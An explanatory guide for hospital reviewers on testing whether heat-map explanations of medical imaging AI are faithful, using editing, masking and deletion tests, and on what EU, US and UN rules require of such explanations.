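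$$\mathrm{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denies or refers} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - \Pr(\text{denies or refers} \mid \text{control edit})$$

Here "refers" means that the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that always answers "no" scores zero, because it also misses the lesions that are still there. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored between 0.27 and 0.47 and still reported 41 to 62 per cent of the erased lesions.

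Some of those reports may have been correct. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, also reported the finding in 54.7 per cent of their readings of erased images. That figure comes from only 32 images, but it means nobody can assume the software removed every sign of disease. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings generally indicated that the erasures had worked, yet the leading models still reported 45 per cent of the erased polyps. Before counting flips, the hospital reviewer should ask a radiologist who does not know what the software changed to read a sample of the edited films.

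If a vendor trains its detector on edited images, the detector can learn to recognise the editing. Gurram therefore tested models with editing tools that had not been used in their training. After these edits, models trained without matched control edits missed an intact lesion in 43 per cent of images, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for models trained with control edits, so an auditor should use a different editing tool from the vendor's.

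### Adding disease to a normal film

The suspected cue can also be another disease, since a pneumonia detector might raise its score for anything that makes a patient look ill. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) combined two existing image generators into a tool for testing this. The user supplies a real chest X-ray and a short description of a finding, such as "right upper lobe mass", and the tool redraws the X-ray with that finding.

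Two radiology readers checked 800 edited films, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal films. They judged 93 per cent realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the films meant to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76 and 70 per cent, so Cooke and colleagues left them out of the later tests.

They then compared the outputs of four publicly available models on normal films and on edited versions of the same films. They converted each output to a percentile rank among that model's outputs for the whole collection, because the models use different scales. In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. Ark+ was the least affected overall, yet adding a lung mass raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs (oedema) rose by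 58 to 75 points.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use unrelated disease as a shortcut. This is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the tool often changed more than they asked. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 per cent of the films meant to show oedema and in 35 to 50 per cent of those meant to show other findings. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such a film is correct. The researchers removed unrealistic films and those with extra findings outside their list of eight, but an enlarged heart was on the list, so films with that extra finding stayed in.

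Ark+ and ElixrB also tended to report oedema whatever finding the tool had added. They may use any disease as a cue for oedema, or the redrawing may have made the lungs look slightly hazy. A useful control would be to have the tool redraw each film without adding a finding, then subtract the effect of redrawing alone.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real and edited films together. Its AUC for pneumonia on new films from the NIH was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for a similar model trained only on real films. It largely stopped responding to unrelated findings. But the researchers had requested only one finding per edited film, and the new model tended to miss other findings when one was present. If a vendor says it has removed a cue by training on edited images, an auditor should also check whether the model now misses findings that occur together.

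Image generators can change properties that have no single location in the image, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe a tool that redraws a film as if the beam had entered from the other side. Separate classifiers recognised the new direction in 99.6 per cent of the edited films and the patient's original sex in 94.8 per cent, but matched the original record of fluid around the lungs in only 72.6 per cent. Some of those mismatches would also occur on unedited films, but if the tool adds or removes fluid, a change in the detector's output can't be attributed to the beam direction alone. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also warns that a generated image may reflect what the generator has learned about realistic films,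 or an artefact of the process, rather than how the classifier decides.

### Hiding the lungs, or everything else

An auditor with no particular cue in mind can hide the region that ought to matter and see how well the model still performs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They prepared five versions of each film:

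- the full film
- the lungs blacked out along their outline
- a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs visible
- only the rectangle visible

They trained networks of the same design on each version and tested them on all five. Networks that had never seen the area inside the rectangle still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.60, so the networks had found information beyond these three. A radiology resident who read films with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible.

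Those networks had only the margins to learn from, so their results show that the margins contain information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary detector uses it. The networks trained on full films are closer to the vendor's detector, and they did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs. For pneumonia, they stayed above chance until the black area covered the whole film.

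This comparison is partly biased against the lungs. A film that shows only the lungs is mostly black, unlike the full films a network is trained on. Fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart also lie partly or wholly outside the lung outline, so a network can legitimately use those areas. The pneumonia result is the most worrying because the signs of pneumonia are in the lungs. The hospital reviewer could adapt the test by hiding the lungs on one copy of each film and an equally large area elsewhere on another.

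Hiding regions can also give false reassurance. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina, using networks trained to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose the disease from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 when the photographs showed only the disc and 0.58 when they showed everything else, roughly as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks had apparently learned to treat a large visible disc as a sign of glaucoma, although the size of the disc alone doesn't indicate the disease. Hiding regions hadn't revealed this problem because the networks were using the right region, but for the wrong reason.

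### Deletion and insertion curves

Vendors may also present curves made by editing as proof that their maps are faithful. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two common ones. For a deletion curve, software removes pixels in the order that the map ranks them, most important first, and records the class probability after each step. An insertion curve starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If $x_{-\alpha}$ is the image after removing the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels, $x_{+\alpha}$ the image after restoring that fraction and $P$ the class probability, the two scores are the areas under the curves:

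$$D = \int_0^1 P(x_{-\alpha})\,d\alpha, \qquad I = \int_0^1 P(x_{+\alpha})\,d\alpha$$

A faithful map should make the probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so $D$ should be small and $I$ large.

These scores can disagree about which of two maps is better. Suppose a film carries two copies of the hospital tag, either of which is enough for the model. Let $l$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ be 1 if the lung and the two tags are visible and 0 if not, and let

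$$P = 0.4\,l + 0.6\,\max(t_1, t_2)$$

One map ranks the lung first, and another ranks a tag first. Removing or restoring one region at a time, and joining the points with straight lines, gives:

| Order of regions in the map | Deletion | Area $D$ | Insertion | Area $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, tag 1, tag 2 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.57 | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.63 |
| Tag 1, lung, tag 2 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.70 |

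The map that ranks the lung first does better on deletion but worse on insertion than the map that ranks a tag first. A vendor who reported only the deletion score could truthfully say that the more reassuring map performed better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such reversals can occur between any two of three other common tests, including one that removes the highlighted features and one that keeps only those features. They argue that each test is based on a different interpretation of the explanation, so an auditor has to justify the choice of test for the decision at hand. For example, insertion comes closer than deletion to testing whether the tag alone can produce a diagnosis of pneumonia.

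Both curves also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. A film full of grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training, so the network may respond to the filling itself. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a classifier may report a balloon if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ordinary photographs and measured the effect on the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they covered more patches, the predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important patches first. The researchers then compared LIME explanations of the network with random ones by covering the patches each ranked highest. The predictions changed at about the same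 rate in every case, so the test couldn't distinguish real explanations from random ones on this network.

A vision transformer can avoid the problem because software can leave out image patches without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this, most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same, and explanations of its predictions clearly beat random ones. Training a convolutional network on images with missing patches also helped, but the retrained copy is not the model that the hospital will install.

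More natural-looking fillings can put back the cue that the edit was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) discusses the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a map correctly highlights the snow, an image generator will fill the gap with more snow, because snow fits the scene. The prediction won't change, and the correct map will get a poor score. A generator that fills in the corner of an X-ray could similarly restore the grain or exposure that identified the hospital.

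Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking in the deletion test changed greatly with the filling used to replace pixels. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network had learned from. They also proved that the best method can depend on the filling even in a linear model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal if zeros replace the pixels, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test adds uniform noise. A vendor could therefore choose the filling that favours its map. The reviewer should fix the filling in advance, repeat the test with another one, and include the curve for a random order of pixels.

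### Choosing cues, and cues that act together

The reviewer can edit only the cues that someone has thought of, and maps can suggest some of them. In the chest X-ray study by Sourget and colleagues, SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers on films that the network associated with an enlarged heart. Erasing the pacemakers would show whether they affected the output. Achara and colleagues grouped their maps and found several patterns of suspected cues within the same dataset, which a single average map would have blurred together. A reviewer with such groups should edit films from each.

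The history of the training data can suggest cues that no map would mark. The reviewer can ask the vendor for the hospital, department, scanner, date and file format of every film, and compare the films with pneumonia to those without it. Any property that differs between the two sets is a candidate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several already linked to diagnostic models, including the scanner's manufacturer, surgical skin markings, chest drains and side markers. A model that uses only the records, with no images, gives a quick measure of how much these properties reveal. Sourget and colleagues built one from birth year, sex and beam direction, and its AUC for an enlarged heart was 0.77.

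Results for subgroups can narrow the list of suspected cues. If the detector raises false alarms on 12 per cent of emergency films but only 4 per cent of others, the reviewer can look for how the emergency films differ, such as a text label or a cable across the chest, and edit one difference at a time.

Changing one thing at a time can miss cues that act together. In the example with two tags, removing either tag leaves the score unchanged, although the tags together account for 0.6 of it. The opposite case is a detector that raises its score only when a film has both a portable scanner's label and a chest tube. Adding either one to a clean film would have no effect. To detect both kinds of combination, the reviewer needs four versions of each film, with neither cue, only cue $a$, only cue $b$, and both:

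$$\text{interaction} = S_{ab} - S_a - S_b + S_0$$

If the cues affect the score independently, the result is zero. For the two tags, the result is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.4 = -0.6$, because the second tag adds nothing once the first is there. If the label and the tube raise the score by 0.6 only when both are present, the result is $+0.6$. Ten suspected cues form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, too many for most audits, so the reviewer should start with pairs that often occur together in the training films.

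## What the rules ask of explanations

The hospital reviewer can run an editing test only if the vendor gives access to the detector, and may also want the vendor to explain individual diagnoses. Some laws require information about the detector's performance and limits, such as how often it misses pneumonia in patients over 80. Others require reasons for individual decisions, such as why the detector flagged a particular patient's X-ray.

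| | Performance and limits | Reasons for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 13, to the organisation using the system | Article 86, to the person affected, for listed uses only |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No comparable duty | Article 15, to the person affected, for fully automated decisions |
| EU Digital Services Act | Articles 15, 37 and 40, to the public, auditors, regulators and researchers | Article 17, to the user whose content the platform restricts |
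| Medical device law, EU and US | To the regulator or assessment body, and to users | None for image analysis |
| UN vehicle regulations | To the approval authority | None |

### What a vendor must tell a hospital under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the vendor is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, medical AI is high-risk only if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from a notified body, an independent assessor. Diagnostic software such as the pneumonia detector generally needs this approval.

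Under *Article 13* of the amended Act, published by the European Commission, the provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the tested level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower it or create risks. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients. If the vendor knows the detector does worse on films from portable scanners, the instructions should disclose it.

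The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that the Act doesn't prescribe heat maps, SHAP or any other method. A vendor can therefore comply without providing a heat map, but providing one isn't enough, because the hospital can't tell from a red patch over the lung how often the detector is wrong.

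Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct. Suppose they state that the map shows what the detector relied on, but the map stays the same when the reviewer randomizes the detector's weights. The hospital would then have a good argument that the instructions break this requirement, even though the Act never mentions faithfulness.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13, and Article 14 on human oversight, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics and recruitment. They will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028.

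Many detectors will remain exempt from the duties for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include detectors in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

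By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit some of the Act's duties, including Article 13. A reviewer deciding on a detector now should therefore write the information listed in Article 13 into the purchase contract.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

*Article 86* gives a person the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

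The right covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. The pneumonia detector is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists its use, so patients generally can't use Article 86. Annex III does list emergency patient triage, so they might be able to if the hospital used the detector to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

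A heat map would explain neither a triage decision nor the system's role in it. A patient would need to know, for example, that the score moved them down the queue and that a nurse confirmed the order. The hospital could explain this without knowing whether the detector had relied on a hospital tag.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus leaves that general start date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in that part and doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then.

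*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Legal scholars writing for AlgoSoc expect the article to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often provides that right already.

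### Reasons "actually applied"

The GDPR's right to an explanation comes closest to requiring a faithful one. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified its scope in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this explanation contradicted the facts.

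The EU court held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company also had to explain the difference.

A heat map alone would probably fail this standard, because even a faithful one marks only a location. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. An editing test gives that kind of information for an image, for example that the score would have been 0.40 instead of 0.93 without the marker in the corner.

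The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the explanation was true. Its expert had proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The EU court didn't adopt such a test. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrets, or citing other people's data, must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority could then compare the company's explanation with its model, but the EU court didn't specify how.

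The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A diagnosis will usually fall outside the rule if a radiologist makes it after reviewing the detector's output. But in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily. A patient could make a similar argument about a hospital whose doctors almost never overrule the detector.

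### Content moderation: reasons for users and access for auditors

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users clear and specific reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or against its terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform that limits the reach of a photograph in the EU must explain why to the user who posted it. The explanation must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or term it applied, and whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision.

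Article 17 mainly requires an explanation of the policy. If a platform removed the photograph of the journalist beside a bra, it could comply by citing its nudity rule and mentioning that software had flagged the picture, without revealing that the bra had raised the score. A heat map wouldn't satisfy Article 17, because it gives neither the rule nor the facts.

Other parts of the Act are more useful for investigating the classifier. Article 15 requires all but small platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data. Article 40 lets regulators make these platforms explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society,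 under a detailed procedure in use since October 2025.

An auditor with this access could ask for error rates on matched photographs of men and women, which would be more informative than heat maps. Under the Omnibus, examinations of AI within the largest platforms start with the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

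### Medical devices: evidence that the detector works

EU device law already applies to the pneumonia detector. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended, and instructions that state its performance and remaining risks. It doesn't require reasons for each diagnosis. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, covers how these rules apply alongside the AI Act. The law firm Reed Smith confirms in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that medical devices remain subject to both laws after the Omnibus.

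Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation forbids text or pictures that mislead users by attributing to a device properties it doesn't have. This could matter when a vendor advertises a heat map as showing "why the AI made this diagnosis", because that is a claim about the device, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its main proposal, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It recommends what vendors should submit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft treats explainability as an important factor in demonstrating safety and effectiveness. It was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

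The FDA's draft includes an example model card (a short, standard summary of a model) and an appendix on usability testing. A usability test can show whether radiologists understand a heat map and use it as the vendor intended, but they could do both even if the map didn't depend on the model.

Under the FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a vendor can ask the agency to authorise a plan for future changes, then make those changes without a new application each time. A hospital could therefore receive an updated detector while its file still contains tests of the old version's maps. Rules for written explanations are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August asking how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

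The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator also published joint transparency principles on 13 June 2024, a date listed by the industry site MedDeviceGuide. The principles define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A vendor that reports performance thoroughly but can't explain the network's logic can still follow them.

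One US rule does depend on whether doctors can see the reasons for a recommendation. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't need to rely mainly on the software. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia detector would remain under FDA regulation even if its heat map were perfectly faithful.

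### Vehicles: a record of events

The AI Act has little direct effect on cars. EU vehicle-approval law is one of the product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to these laws, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 aren't among them. The Omnibus states that these product laws will in due course include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so vehicle law may then contain its own version of the transparency duty.

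For now, the main rules come from the United Nations. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer must document the system's design and safety analysis for the approval authority, which examines the documents and tests the vehicle. The car must also record certain events, such as the system switching on, signalling the driver to take over or beginning an emergency manoeuvre.

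Neither a heat map nor a log of written reasons would satisfy any of these requirements. The record helps an investigator establish who or what was driving and what happened next, but not why the car braked.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving, scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer could include heat maps in that evidence, and the approval authority would have to judge what the heat maps prove. UN regulations apply only in countries that have adopted them, so an auditor has to check which ones are in force locally. The United States doesn't use this approval system and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

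### When an explanation counts as a safeguard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available", and to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. A vendor could present a heat map as one of these tools, but Article 14 doesn't require the vendor to show that the map is faithful or that it helps anyone notice an error. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model.

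Advice on compliance can rest on the same assumption. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13 and describes them as directly providing information relevant to explaining an output. Some techniques do this for some models, but a developer who followed the advice using guided backpropagation could give hospitals an outline of the ribs that doesn't explain the model's output.

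An assessor has some grounds for asking for more, because the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and providers to manage foreseeable risks. If the provider's risk analysis lists "the radiologist will see the map and reject wrong outputs" as a control, the assessor can ask how often radiologists did so in a test. The technical standards that will spell out these duties could make such a test routine, but they are delayed, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties.

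### Should the law require explanations?

DeGrave and colleagues concluded from their COVID-19 audit that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using a model in clinics. In their view, someone has to examine what a model relies on before it reaches patients, because even tests at another hospital can miss a cue that both hospitals' images share.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warn against requiring explanations. When a heat map highlights an area, people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. They want regulators to require thorough validation instead of explanations, at several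 hospitals and in different groups of patients.

The two positions overlap. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly object to explaining individual diagnoses to doctors and patients, and they accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors find faults in a model. DeGrave and colleagues used maps this way. The two positions differ mainly on whether a hospital may use a well-validated model that nobody can explain.

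Defenders of required explanations can reply that the comparison with drugs is incomplete, because a hospital's new scanner might change how a detector performs but wouldn't change a drug's effect. Supporters of validation can answer that better validation would catch this problem, as matching patients did in the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues. But validation can miss a cue that nobody has recorded or suspected.

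Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, rejects explanations added to opaque models afterwards. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require vendors to report how well the best interpretable alternative performs. The hospital reviewer could request this information today.

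Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of records, such as criminal histories, where each variable already has a meaning, unlike a pixel in an image. For images, Rudin and colleagues developed networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and add up the similarities to reach a decision. These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, so they can't differ from it as a separate heat map can.

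Even when a network accurately shows which stored image it matched, a person may misread the match. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that JPEG compression and small deliberate changes could make such a network match image parts that look unrelated to a person. A detector of this kind might match a patient's lung to a stored picture of pneumonia because both films have the same scanner grain. The displayed match would be real, but the radiologist would probably draw the wrong conclusion from it.

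Barbosa and colleagues take a middle position, that explanations complement clinical validation but don't replace it. The evidence from medical imaging fits that view, provided that someone tests the explanations too. If a law required only a heat map, vendors could easily comply by supplying a misleading one. Requiring them to report which spurious cues they had tested, and how much each one changed the output, would make it harder to comply without learning something about the model.

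### What an audit file should contain

None of these rules gives the hospital reviewer a checklist for heat maps. If the file for the pneumonia detector cites an explanation as a reason for approval, it should contain:

1. The exact claim that the explanation supports. "The model looks at the lungs" is too vague. "Removing the side marker changes fewer than 2 per cent of diagnoses" is a claim that evidence can contradict. The file should also name the legal duty, if any, that the explanation is meant to meet.

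2. The model version and its checksum, the code that prepares the films, the attribution method and all its settings, including the baseline, the layer and any masking or smoothing. The maps must come from the installed model, since two models can agree on every real film and still produce different maps.

3. The way someone chose the films, how many maps they made and how many they left out. The sample should include wrong diagnoses and films from every site.

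4. The results of the randomization tests, with signed and unsigned scores, reference values for unrelated maps, and a pass mark set beforehand.

5. The results of the editing tests, with control edits, confidence intervals and separate figures for each site. The file should list the cues that the auditor considered but couldn't test.

6. The detector's performance at hospitals outside the training data, by patient group, with a note of what those hospitals have in common with the original ones.

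7. A reader study, if the file counts the explanation as a safeguard. It should report how often radiologists corrected wrong outputs with the score alone and with the map.

8. The names of those who ran each test, who paid them, and what access the vendor refused.

9. The changes that would make the evidence out of date, such as a new model version, scanner or file format, and the person responsible for repeating the tests.

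A vendor may be unable to supply some of these items, especially for a detector already on the market. If items 2 to 5 are missing, the reviewer can still approve the detector based on its measured performance, but shouldn't list the heat map among the reasons for approval. If item 7 is missing, the risk assessment shouldn't rely on the map to help radiologists catch errors.
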